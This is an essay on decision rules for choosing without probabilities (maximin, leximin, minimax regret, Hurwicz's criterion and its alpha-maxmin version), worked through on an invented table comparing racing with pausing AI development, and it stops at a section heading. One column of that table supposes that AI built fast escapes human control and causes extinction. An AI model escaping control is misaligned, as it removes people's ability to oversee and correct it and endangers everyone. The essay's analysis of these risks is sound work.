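# Minimax regret and other decision rules for when every option risks catastrophe

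## Choosing without probabilities when every worst case is a catastrophe

The standard advice in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is to weigh each possible result by its probability. Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed other rules for choices without usable probabilities. The best known is maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible results. It gives no guidance when every option has the same worst result. The choice between developing advanced AI as fast as possible and slowing or halting its development can be such a case, because either course could lead to human extinction. Minimax regret and several other rules still rank the options, but not all in the same order.

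### Options, states and payoffs

An option is something the decision maker can choose, and the menu is the set of all available options. A state is one way the world might be that the decision maker does not control. The payoff is the utility (a numerical value) of what an option yields in a state. Decision theorists usually put payoffs in a table with options as rows and states as columns. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a walk without an umbrella is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains, while a walk with an umbrella is comfortable either way.

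The columns should describe states chosen so that the decision does not affect which one is true. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, "lives long" and "dies young" would be bad columns, because smoking makes an early death more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead using the ways the smoker's body might be disposed to react to smoking. That disposition is the same whatever the smoker decides.

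Once the columns are well chosen, we can discard any dominated option without using probabilities. One option dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In the walk example, neither option dominates, because the umbrella is better in rain and worse in dry weather.

Where there are probabilities, the usual rule is to maximise expected utility:

EU(option) = the sum, over all states, of p(state) × payoff(option, state)

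Suppose the very comfortable stroll is worth 18, the comfortable one 15 and the miserable one 0. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, while taking it guarantees 15. At a 50% chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it drops to 9, so taking the umbrella is better. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is one in six.

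In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished cases where the chances can be measured, now called risk, from cases where they cannot. Decision theorists commonly say that a decision maker is in ignorance when the possible states are listed but have no probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), calls this Knightian uncertainty and reserves "ignorance" for the worse situation of not even knowing what harms are possible. He also describes a middle ground, bounded uncertainty, in which a regulator knows only that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%.

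### Order and distance

Some decision rules require only the order of the payoffs, while others also require the size of the gaps between them. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of information are written as ordinary numbers.

An ordinal utility scale records only the order of results, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Averages on such a scale are therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one between results numbered 2 and 4 and the other between results numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top result is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the four results stays the same, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and the second gamble now looks better.

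Theorists since Frank Ramsey in 1926 have used lotteries to measure the distance between outcomes on a scale of preference. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A theorist can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers at the end points are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4.

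(There is an oddity here for anyone who hopes to avoid probabilities altogether. The usual way of measuring payoffs relies on lotteries with known chances. Those are not chances of the states in the table, though, and there are constructions of the scale that do without lotteries.)

*Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a summary of the common rules, separates dominance, which depends only on the order of payoffs, from average payoff and expected utility, which assume measured distances between them. Dominance needs only the order within each state's column. Maximin doesn't use distances either, but it needs a single order across the whole table, because an option's worst payoff may fall in a different state from its rival's.

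### Maximin and the case for it

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest:

choose the option that maximises [the minimum, over all states, of payoff(option, state)]

John von Neumann had proposed the idea for games against an intelligent opponent. The statistician Abraham Wald, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), worked out the properties of minimax strategies as part of a general theory of statistical decisions. Minimax applies the same idea to losses, choosing the strategy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Here the "opponent" is nature, which isn't trying to make anyone lose. On the walk, the worst payoff is 15 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so a maximin chooser carries the umbrella however unlikely rain is.

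That is excessive when there is a weather forecast, but the case for maximin rests on situations where nothing like a forecast exists. Sunstein makes that case by first considering what else a regulator might try. The regulator could wait for better information, but delay has its own disadvantages, and calculating them would require the missing information. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator can go ahead without probabilities, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This does not help when both costs and benefits range from zero to $900 billion, or to extinction. The regulator could also treat every state as equally likely, which is the Laplace rule. Sunstein thinks this is arbitrary, because someone with no reason to believe that one state is likelier than another also has no reason to believe that they are equally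 likely.

Without probabilities, the worst case can seem like the only reliable guide. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein takes up, imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the chances would take the second. Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser cannot rely on any probabilities, cares little for gains above what maximin guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options very hard to accept.

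Economists objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, since it could mean turning down a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown. His reply seems right when nothing is known about the probabilities, but it is weaker when they have known bounds. If the chance of disaster is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin ignores that range even though it plainly matters, as Sunstein concedes.

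A more radical objection, from Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, is that this kind of ignorance does not exist, because people's choices can always be read as if they had assigned probabilities. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty about cars and strangers. This is a fair reply to the claim that choosing proves knowledge, but it does not settle the harder part of Savage's position, which is whether a consistent chooser has to act as though some set of probabilities were true.

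Sunstein himself worries about the cost of avoiding worst cases. A society might face ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each of which it could remove at great expense. After paying to remove one, it may have nothing left for an ordinary disaster with a 90% chance of happening. He therefore wants regulators to consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they give up by avoiding it. If one option has a best payoff of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6, maximin selects the first. That may well be sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor nuisance. Sunstein's test is sensible, but it already goes beyond maximin, because it uses the best payoffs and the size of the differences between payoffs as well as the worst payoffs.

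Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and playing safe means giving up little. He also warns that the rule is problematic when removing one worst case creates new uncertain risks. If one of those risks is as bad as the worst case it replaced, the two options' worst cases are equally bad.

### A table on which maximin ties

The table below has that feature and will serve as the running example for comparing the rules. Its numbers are invented. Real entries would have to come from evidence and argument about AI and about the other dangers a pause might leave in place.

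| | S1: AI is safe and no other danger looms | S2: AI built fast escapes control; slower work would have prevented it | S3: another catastrophe strikes during a pause; the AI would have prevented it | S4: extinction comes either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Pausing | 90 | 85 | 0 | 0 |

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible, and pausing means halting or slowing its development for a time. Extinction has a payoff of 0. In S1 everything goes well, and pausing loses ten points because the benefits arrive later. The payoffs of 85 in S2 and 80 in S3 are a little lower than those in S1, on the assumption that facing a serious danger leaves a world somewhat worse off.

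Each column describes how the world would respond to either option because, as the smoker example showed, the states must not depend on the choice. In S2, for instance, AI is dangerous if built fast and manageable if built slowly, whether or not anyone builds it fast. "Humanity survives" and "humanity goes extinct" would not work as columns, because racing or pausing might change which of them comes true.

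The numbers also reflect a judgement about extinction. On the lottery method, a payoff of 90 for pausing in S1 means the decision maker is indifferent between late safe AI and a gamble with a 90% chance of safe AI now and a 10% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble even at far better odds. Someone who would accept at most a one in a thousand chance of extinction would have to replace the 90 with 99.9. The invented figures keep the arithmetic simple, but using them assumes that extinction is a limited loss that enough benefit can outweigh.

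With probabilities, we could choose between the options in the table by comparing their expected utilities. If the four states have probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, racing has an expected utility of 78 and pausing has 71.5. If we shift twenty percentage points from S1 to S2, racing falls to 58 and pausing to 70.5. Two people could therefore agree on every payoff and still disagree about what to do, only because one of them finds S2 more likely.

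Without probabilities, the obvious test is dominance. Racing has the higher payoff in S1 and S3, pausing has the higher payoff in S2, and the two are equal in S4, so neither dominates. Both have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin ranks them equally.

S4 alone is enough to produce the tie, because everyone dies in that state whatever anyone does. Every option therefore has a worst payoff of 0, and the other columns cannot affect the result. Suppose pausing had payoffs of 100, 85, 80 and 0. It would match racing in three states and save the world in S2, where racing ends in catastrophe, yet maximin would still rank the two equally. Deleting S4 on the grounds that nobody can do anything about it would not break the tie in the original table, because racing still has a payoff of 0 in S2 and pausing has a payoff of 0 in S3.

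Gardiner would let the decision maker consider only realistic threats, which breaks the tie. If the decision maker dismisses S3 and S4 as far-fetched, pausing wins, with a worst payoff of 85 against 0 for racing. If they dismiss S2 and S4 instead, racing wins by 80 to 0. But the choice then depends entirely on which catastrophe they decide to take seriously, and it is hard to see that decision as anything but a rough judgement of probability.

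Another repair keeps all four states. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties on the second-worst payoff, then the third-worst, and so on. From worst to best, the payoffs are 0, 0, 80, 100 for racing and 0, 0, 85, 90 for pausing. Leximin therefore favours pausing, whose third-worst payoff is 85 against 80 for racing. This is a weak basis for so large a decision, since the two figures belong to different states and leximin would give the same answer if the difference were a hundredth of a point. The result also depends on how finely the states are divided. If a pandemic and a war are listed as two separate versions of S3, with the same payoffs in each, pausing has three zeros to racing's two, and leximin favours racing instead.

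Maximin doesn't use all the information in the table. Racing has the higher best payoff, 100 against 90, and the Hurwicz criterion gives some weight to each option's best case as well as its worst. Minimax regret uses the difference between the two options' payoffs in each column. For someone who has no idea which column describes the real world, does either the best payoffs or these differences give a reason to race or to pause?

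## Minimax regret from Niehans to Savage, 1948 to 1951

Minimax regret compares the options within each column of the table. An option's regret in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest. On the running table, it breaks the tie that maximin left and selects pausing by a narrow margin.

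Two people usually get the credit for minimax regret. The earlier is the Swiss economist Niehans (1948), in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen*, an article on how prices form under uncertain expectations. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the rule three years later in a book review. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, credits both, and some German textbooks call it the Niehans-Savage rule. English-language writers often mention only Savage, whose version came out of his reading of Wald's theory of statistics.

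### Wald's losses and Savage's regrets

Wald thought of statistics as deciding what to do, rather than what to believe. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* that Wald's statistician has a set of possible actions, does not know the true state of the world, and suffers a loss that depends on both. The statistician can also pay for more observations before acting. When to stop observing was a practical problem during the war. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could see which method of firing was better. Wald came up with a rule for deciding, after every observation, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or carry on testing.

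Wald's minimax rule ranks procedures by their largest expected loss, but "loss" can mean either a low payoff or a shortfall from the best payoff available in a given state. Often the two are the same. A factory inspector who rightly accepts a good batch loses nothing, and no other decision would have done better. The two differ when the decision maker will do badly in some state whatever they choose.

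Wald had not kept them apart, and Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, did. The paper is a review of Wald's 1950 book, although the journal had asked Savage for an informal exposition of the whole approach, and it came out after Wald had died in an air crash. Savage defined the loss as the shortfall:

regret(option, state) = [the highest payoff any option on the menu gives in that state] − payoff(option, state)

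Savage still called this quantity "loss" in the review. He renamed it "regret" in his 1954 book, though only half-heartedly, according to Giocoli.

Savage used the choice of whether to carry an umbrella as an illustration, which can be worked through with the payoffs given earlier for a walk. Leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 0 if the weather stays dry (18 − 18) and 15 if it rains (15 − 0). Taking it has a regret of 3 in dry weather and 0 in rain. The largest regrets are 15 and 3, so minimax regret, like maximin, favours taking the umbrella. If a dry walk without the umbrella were worth 31, the regret of carrying it in dry weather would rise to 16, and minimax regret would favour leaving it at home. Maximin would still favour taking it, however high the payoff for that dry walk.

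Savage had this sort of thing in mind when he called minimax on plain payoffs ultra-pessimistic. He added that nobody had ever suggested a serious justification for the rule.

### Regret on the running table

To apply the rule to a table, take the best payoff in each column, subtract every entry in that column from it, and note the largest result in each row. Then:

choose the option that minimises [the maximum, over all states, of regret(option, state)]

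Discarding dominated options first makes no difference. A dominated option never has a higher payoff than the option that dominates it, so removing it cannot lower the best payoff in any column.

For racing and pausing, the calculation gives these results:

| | S1: AI is safe | S2: AI built fast escapes control | S3: another catastrophe strikes during a pause | S4: extinction either way | Largest regret |
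|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available payoff | 100 | 85 | 80 | 0 | |
| Regret of racing | 0 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Regret of pausing | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Pausing has the smaller of the two largest regrets, 80 against 85, so the rule selects pausing.

The tie breaks because S4 no longer affects the choice. Both options get the best available payoff there, 0, so the regret is zero for both. It would still be zero if extinction in S4 had a payoff of −1,000 in both rows. In S2 and S3, one option leads to extinction and the other prevents it, and the regret measures how much the better option would have saved. Maximin gives unavoidable catastrophes the same weight as ones that a different choice would have prevented. If some dangers are beyond anyone's control, ignoring them when choosing seems a clear improvement.

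Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an option's largest regret as its maximum distance from optimality across the states. They find minimising it appealing but don't claim that a reasonable person has to do so. They think nearly everyone agrees on rejecting dominated options, and that there are several reasonable ways to choose among the rest, including maximin and expected utility. Sinn is less favourable to the rule because an option's regret depends on which other options are available, a feature he doesn't find convincing.

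"Regret" in this rule does not refer to an emotion. If racing ended in extinction in S2, the regret would be 85 even though nobody would be left to feel sorry. In 1982 David Bell and, in a separate paper, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed theories of how people choose when they expect to feel bad about having missed a better outcome. In Loomes and Sugden's version, a person adjusts the utility of each outcome for this feeling, or for the pleasure of having avoided something worse, and then averages over the states using their probabilities. Such theories are meant to explain what people do, and they need probabilities, which minimax regret does not.

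### How good are the rescued futures?

Whether minimax regret selects pausing depends on two of the invented numbers. Racing's largest regret is the value of the future that pausing would save in S2, and pausing's largest regret is the value of the future that racing would save in S3. If the payoff of pausing in S2 were 75 instead of 85, racing's largest regret would fall to 75. Pausing's largest regret would still be 80, so the rule would select racing.

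It is odd that so much depends on this comparison, because people who argue about racing and pausing mostly argue about how likely the dangers are. The rule does not use that information. On the original numbers, it would select pausing even if S3 were a thousand times likelier than S2. Its choice depends instead on whether a world that has narrowly avoided losing control of AI is better or worse than a world that AI has saved from something else, and few people have a firm view on that.

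Someone might reasonably say that survival is worth about the same in either case. If both payoffs are 80, both options have a largest regret of 80, and minimax regret ties as well. Comparing the second-largest regrets, which are 0 for racing and 10 for pausing, would then favour racing. But that would base the decision on the loss from a delay in the one state where everything goes well, which matters little beside two possible extinctions. The rule is more useful when the possible futures differ a great deal, for example if the other catastrophe in S3 would kill many people but leave a civilisation that could recover. If pausing had a payoff of 60 in S3, its regret there would be only 20, and minimax regret would favour pausing, with a largest regret of 20 against 85 for racing.

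### What the rule does with new information

Savage objected more specifically that minimax on plain payoffs can lead someone to act as if in complete ignorance, however many observations are available. This is a serious fault in a rule for statisticians, whose job is to learn from observations.

The same fault appears in the running table. Suppose a perfectly reliable test would reveal which of the four states is true. The decision maker could then race in S1 and S3 and pause in S2, for payoffs of 100, 85, 80 and 0. The worst payoff is still 0, so maximin gives no reason to take the test, even if taking it doesn't lower any payoff. If it lowered every payoff by one point, the worst payoff would be −1 and maximin would rule the test out. Minimax regret correctly favours the test even then, because the decision maker would be only one point short of the best available payoff in every state,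 compared with a largest regret of 80 or 85 without the test.

However, Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. For example, suppose a weaker test, which again takes one point off the payoff, reveals only whether S1 is true. The obvious plan is to race if S1 is true and to pause otherwise. In S3 that plan has a regret of 81, with 80 from pausing and 1 from the test. Pausing without the test has a largest regret of 80, so the test isn't worth taking under minimax regret. This holds even if S1 is very probably true, when the test would nearly always save a net nine points. Using regrets instead of payoffs removes the influence of disasters that no choice could prevent, but the decision still depends on a single worst case, so information that doesn't improve that case has no value under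 the rule.

### A rule for groups that disagree

Savage thought that individuals did not need minimax regret because, like the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, he believed they always have probabilities to use. The members of a group, however, may hold different opinions and have no agreed way of choosing between them. Minimax regret offers a compromise in which the group acts so that, in Savage's words as quoted by Giocoli, "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

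Suppose one member of a group is certain of S2 and another of S3. The first believes that racing would give up 85 points, and the second believes that pausing would give up 80. Pausing minimizes the largest regret that either member expects. Members who are less certain would expect no more regret than this, because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. The group doesn't have to decide whose opinion is best, but it does have to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include, which Savage admitted was a real difficulty.

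This seems a better defence of the rule than Wald's game against nature, and it suits a dispute over AI in which the parties assign different probabilities. Its weakness is that the rule ignores how many members hold an opinion and how much evidence supports it. If ninety-nine members were certain of S3 and one was certain of S2, the rule would still select the option that the one preferred, as long as the group accepted that member's opinion as reasonable.

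Savage gave up his hope of using minimax to justify the standard methods of statistics, and by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an "acknowledged failure". In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes his views as those of the "personalistic Bayesians", who work with personal probabilities throughout. His disappointment with minimax as a foundation for statistics does not show that a divided group has anything better to use.

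### Mixing racing and pausing

So far the decision maker has had to choose one option outright. Wald's theory, like von Neumann's theory of games, also allows mixed choices, in which a random device picks the option with chances that the decision maker sets in advance. Suppose the device selects racing with probability p. The expected regret in each state is then:

- S1: 10 × (1 − p)
- S2: 85 × p
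- S3: 80 × (1 − p)
- S4: 0

Raising p increases expected regret in S2 and reduces it in S3, so the largest expected regret is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 85p = 80(1 − p) gives p = 80/165, or about 0.48. The largest expected regret is then about 41, roughly half the maximum for either option alone. The regret in S1 is only about 5, so it doesn't affect this result. Mixing doesn't improve the maximin payoff in this table, because every mixture still has a payoff of 0 in S4.

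If a group uses the mixture, the member who is certain of S2 and the member who is certain of S3 each expect to lose about 41 points. Savage had noticed that minimax often divides the sacrifice equally in this way, and he counted it in the rule's favour.

But the 41 is hard to interpret for a choice made only once. After the device has selected an option, the decision maker either races or pauses, and the regret is 85 for racing in S2 or 80 for pausing in S3, never 41. Randomising has an obvious purpose in a game against a person, because it stops the opponent from predicting the move, but a choice against nature has no such opponent.

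Sinn retells an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that still favours tossing a coin. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and a player names a colour and wins $100 if the next ball matches it. People usually offer less to play this game than to play with an urn they know to be half black and half white. Raiffa suggested letting a fair coin name the colour. If the proportions of black and white balls are b and w, the player then has a known chance of winning, 0.5b + 0.5w, which is one half whatever the urn contains.

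The mixture of racing and pausing similarly gives about a 52% chance of preventing the catastrophe in S2 and about a 48% chance of preventing the one in S3. Pausing outright would certainly prevent the catastrophe in S2 but would have no chance of preventing the one in S3. Someone who badly wants a known chance of survival in both states might prefer the mixture. They would have to commit to the result beforehand, because if the device selected racing, the table would be unchanged and the same calculation would lead them to use the device again.

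Mixtures make better sense when the decision maker can divide something up. Charles Manski has studied this case for medical treatment. Suppose there are two treatments for a fatal disease, one of which cures it while the other does nothing, and no one knows which is which. Giving everybody the same treatment may kill the whole population, while giving each treatment to half the patients guarantees that half survive. The weights in the mixture are shares of patients, so the regret in each state is what the population actually suffers, and no coin is involved. The health planner also learns which treatment works and can give it to later patients.

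AI development can't be divided so neatly. If half the world's laboratories paused in S2 while the others raced, and one of the others lost control of its system, the people in the cautious half would die too. In S3, half as much AI might not prevent half of the catastrophe. A partial slowdown therefore needs its own row in the table, with its own estimated payoffs.

If this option gave a fair chance of surviving either danger, its payoffs might be 95, 40, 40 and 0. Its regrets would then be 5, 45, 40 and 0, and the largest, 45, would be well below that of either racing or pausing. If it were instead too fast to be safe and too slow to help, its payoffs might be 95, 0, 0 and 0. Its largest regret would then be 85, which is no better than racing and worse than pausing.

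## Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst cases, from 1951

In 1951, the Polish-American economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that works along the rows of the table instead of down the columns. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, and the decision maker chooses the weight. On the running table, it selects racing, while minimax regret selects pausing.

Hurwicz set out the rule that February in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, traces its history. Hurwicz had in mind decisions for which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. His rule is to choose the option with the highest score, where:

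score(option) = α × [the option's best payoff] + (1 − α) × [the option's worst payoff]

The weight α, called the optimism index, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is maximin, and at 1 it ranks options by their best payoffs alone. On the walk, taking the umbrella scores 15 whatever α is, and leaving it at home scores 18α, so leaving it scores higher only when α is above 5/6.

The rule avoids one of maximin's excesses. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, compares an option worth between 4.8 and 6 with one worth between 4.7 and 950. Maximin selects the first for the sake of a tenth of a point. The Hurwicz criterion selects the second for any α above about 0.0001. (Pittarelli, like several other writers, puts α on the worst payoff, so his α is 1 minus the one used here.)

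When one option has the better worst payoff and the other has the better best payoff, their scores are equal at:

α = [gap between the worst payoffs] / ([gap between the worst payoffs] + [gap between the best payoffs])

In Sunstein's example, one option yields 10 or −5 and the other yields 15 or −6. The second option's worst case is 1 lower and its best case is 5 higher, so Hurwicz's criterion favors it when α, the weight on the best case, is above 1/6. The criterion compares the harm avoided with the benefits given up, as Sunstein asked, but only after someone has chosen α.

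### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring every payoff between the best and the worst, and according to Pettigrew the argument interested him more than the formula did. In a second paper, at the end of 1951, he showed that any rule for choice under ignorance that meets a few plausible conditions can depend only on the best and worst payoffs. Kenneth Arrow helped him tidy the result, and they published it as *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1972) in a volume honouring the economist G. L. S. Shackle.

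Arrow and Hurwicz take complete ignorance to mean that no prior information singles out any state. Someone who works with probabilities can express this only by giving every state the same probability, which requires a fixed list of states. Arrow and Hurwicz do without the fixed list. Their conditions, which Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates, are in words:

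- Choices follow a single ranking of the options, which stays the same when other options join or leave the menu. (Minimax regret fails here, because regrets depend on the menu.)
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- If no option on the menu has different payoffs in two particular states, merging those states into one makes no difference.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.

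The theorem is that any rule meeting these conditions ranks options only by their best and worst payoffs, and that improving either payoff never lowers an option's rank.

Pettigrew gives a simplified proof for three states. Let m be an option's worst payoff, M its best and n anything in between.

1. Compare (m, m, M) with (M, M, m). Neither option distinguishes the first two states, so we can merge them. That leaves (m, M) and (M, m), which differ only in how the states are labelled, so the two options rank equally.
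2. (M, M, m) and (m, M, M) also differ only in labels. Therefore (m, m, M) ranks equally with (m, M, M).
3. By the last condition, (m, n, M) ranks no lower than (m, m, M) and no higher than (m, M, M). Those two rank equally, so (m, n, M) ranks equally with both, whatever n is.

If m is extinction, the second step implies that an option leading to extinction in two states out of three is exactly as good as one leading to it in only one. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject at least one of the conditions. Merging is the obvious one to reject, although Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance is sensitive to how the states are divided.

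The problem remains even if the states are removed altogether. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, describe each option only by the set of results it could have. They keep a condition on menus and add one about shared results. For example, if one option is certain to yield 90 and another 10, and extinction then becomes a possible result of both, the second should not overtake the first. This sounds hard to deny, but the two conditions together again imply that only the best and worst results count.

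Other rules besides Hurwicz's formula meet the conditions of both theorems, including maximin, maximin with ties broken by the best payoff, and some rules whose weights change with the size of the payoffs. The formula with a fixed α follows if we also require that rescaling all the utilities never changes the choice, and add conditions on strict dominance and continuity. Maskin credits this result to the mathematician John Milnor.

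### Racing wins for any α above zero

On the running table, the scores are:

| | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 100α |
| Pausing | 90 | 0 | 90α |

Racing therefore wins for every α above 0. At exactly 0 the rule is maximin and the options tie.

The same thing happens whenever the worst payoffs are equal. The second term of the formula is then the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the best payoffs alone. A deep pessimist with an α of 0.01 makes the same choice as an optimist with an α of 0.99, even though the rule is meant as a compromise between hope and caution.

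Both options have their best payoff in S1, where AI is safe, and their worst in S4, where extinction happens either way. Their scores therefore equal the expected utilities for someone who gives S1 a probability of α and S4 a probability of 1 − α. Pausing cannot save anyone in either state, so the scores differ only because delay lowers the payoff in S1 by ten points. The criterion would still select racing even if racing led to extinction in both S2 and S3 and pausing had a payoff of 90 in both.

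α matters only if the worst payoffs differ. Suppose a pause left time to build refuges, so that some people survived in S3 and S4, and pausing had a payoff of 20 in each. Pausing would then score 90α + 20(1 − α), while racing would still score 100α. Racing scores higher only if α is above 2/3. With an α of 0.5, pausing scores 55 and racing 50. If the refuges raised the payoff to only 1 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 1/11, and a fairly pessimistic decision maker would race.

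### Where α could come from

One answer is that α reflects the chooser's temperament. In *Epistemic Risk and Picking Priors I* (2022), Pettigrew treats weights of this kind as attitudes to risk, with risk-inclined people putting more weight on the better cases. This works well enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With the refuges in place, though, a laboratory head with an α of 0.8 would race and one with an α of 0.5 would pause, and on this view neither would be making a mistake. Most of the people who would die if the choice went badly would have had no say in whose temperament determined it.

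A simple reference choice could at least measure α. Maskin's proof uses an option with a best payoff of 1, a worst payoff of 0 and unknown probabilities. The certain payoff that the decision maker finds equally good is their α. On the running table's scale, if someone were indifferent between a certain future worth 30 and an option that could bring either 100 or extinction, their α would be 0.3.

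It would be easier to ask about money. Someone who would swap the $100 bet on Raiffa's urn for a certain $40 has an α of 0.4, provided that dollars are a fair measure of utility for them. But applying that figure to extinction relies on the condition that rescaling the payoffs never changes the choice. People may be relaxed about unknown odds with $100 at stake and very cautious with everyone's survival at stake. The payoffs would already reflect part of that caution, but there is little reason to expect the rest to stay constant. If the weights can vary with the stakes, the $100 bet is weak evidence of the α someone would use for extinction.

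In experiments on ambiguity, the economists' word for unknown probabilities, the experimenter also has to know which probabilities a person takes seriously before estimating how optimistic they are. The estimate of 0.4 assumes that the person thinks the urn could contain any proportion of winning balls. If they are sure that the proportion is between 30% and 70%, the expected winnings lie between $30 and $70, and the same $40 implies an α of only 0.25. Even a good estimate of how people bet would not show how anyone ought to choose between catastrophes.

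A public body could instead set one α for everybody. Hayashi (2021), in *Collective decision under ignorance*, treats the rule as an expression of the precautionary principle and examines how to combine the preferences of people who use it. Hayashi shows that the Pareto axiom, which requires the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer, implies dictatorship, where the group adopts one member's preferences.

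The conflict can arise with just two citizens who both have an α of 0.3. Suppose one policy would give 100 to one citizen and 0 to the other, with an unknown state determining which, and a second policy would give each of them 40 for certain. Each citizen scores the first policy at 30 and so prefers the second. A public body that averages their payoffs prefers the first, because its average is 50 in either state. The body could still publish an α and defend it, but it could not claim merely to be carrying out the citizens' own preferences.

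### Applying α to a range of probabilities

The urn with between 30% and 70% winning balls is a case of partial knowledge, which the 1951 formula has no way to use. A later version applies α to the expected utilities under a set of probability distributions that the decision maker considers possible:

score(option) = α × [the option's highest expected utility over the set] + (1 − α) × [its lowest expected utility over the set]

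Economists call this α-maxmin expected utility. Pittarelli credits the suggestion to another 1951 paper by Hurwicz. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace its modern development through Marinacci (2002) and Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004). If the set contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes Hurwicz's original criterion, and if it contains only one, the rule becomes expected utility. With α at 0, it is the maxmin expected utility rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989.

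Pittarelli's main example is a container of objects, of which 70% are black and 30% white, and 60% are spheres and 40% cylinders. Nobody knows how the colours and shapes are combined, so the share of white spheres could be anything from 0 to 30%, and the share of black cylinders anything from 10% to 40%. Guessing "white sphere" for an object drawn at random has a utility of 540 if right and −50 if wrong, so its expected utility lies between −50 and 127. Guessing "black cylinder" has a utility of 10 if right and −1 if wrong, so its expected utility lies between 0.1 and 3.4. A cautious person with an α of 0 guesses "black cylinder". Of these two guesses, "white sphere" ranks higher once α is above about 0.29.

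In the running table, this version breaks the tie between the worst cases. Suppose everyone agrees that S3 and S4 each have a probability of 10%, but S2 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and S1 takes the rest. Racing's expected utility is then between 58 and 78, and pausing's is between 70.5 and 71.5. The lowest values differ because S4 can no longer have a probability of 100%. Racing wins only if α is above about 0.66, so a pessimist and an optimist can disagree again.

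That improvement requires bounds on the probabilities, which a decision maker in complete ignorance lacks. Choosing α can also be hard to distinguish from choosing a probability within those bounds. Here both options do best when the probability of S2 is 10% and worst when it is 30%, so an α of 0.66 has the same effect as giving S2 a probability of about 17%. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports Strat's proposal to interpret the weight on the worst case as the decision maker's subjective probability that the uncertainty will resolve unfavourably.

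Bardier and colleagues consider what someone could conclude without choosing a value for α. Under their "hope-and-prepare" preferences, one option ranks above another only if it does at least as well in both the best and the worst scenario, and strictly better in one of them. They compare this to basketball scouts who judge young players by their "ceiling" and "floor". If the two comparisons disagree, the options are incomparable, and choosing a value for α is a way to force a decision. On the original running table, racing ranks above pausing without any α, because their floors are equal and racing has the higher ceiling. With a range of probabilities for S2, racing still has the higher ceiling but pausing has the higher floor, so the options are incomparable.

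### The outcomes in the middle

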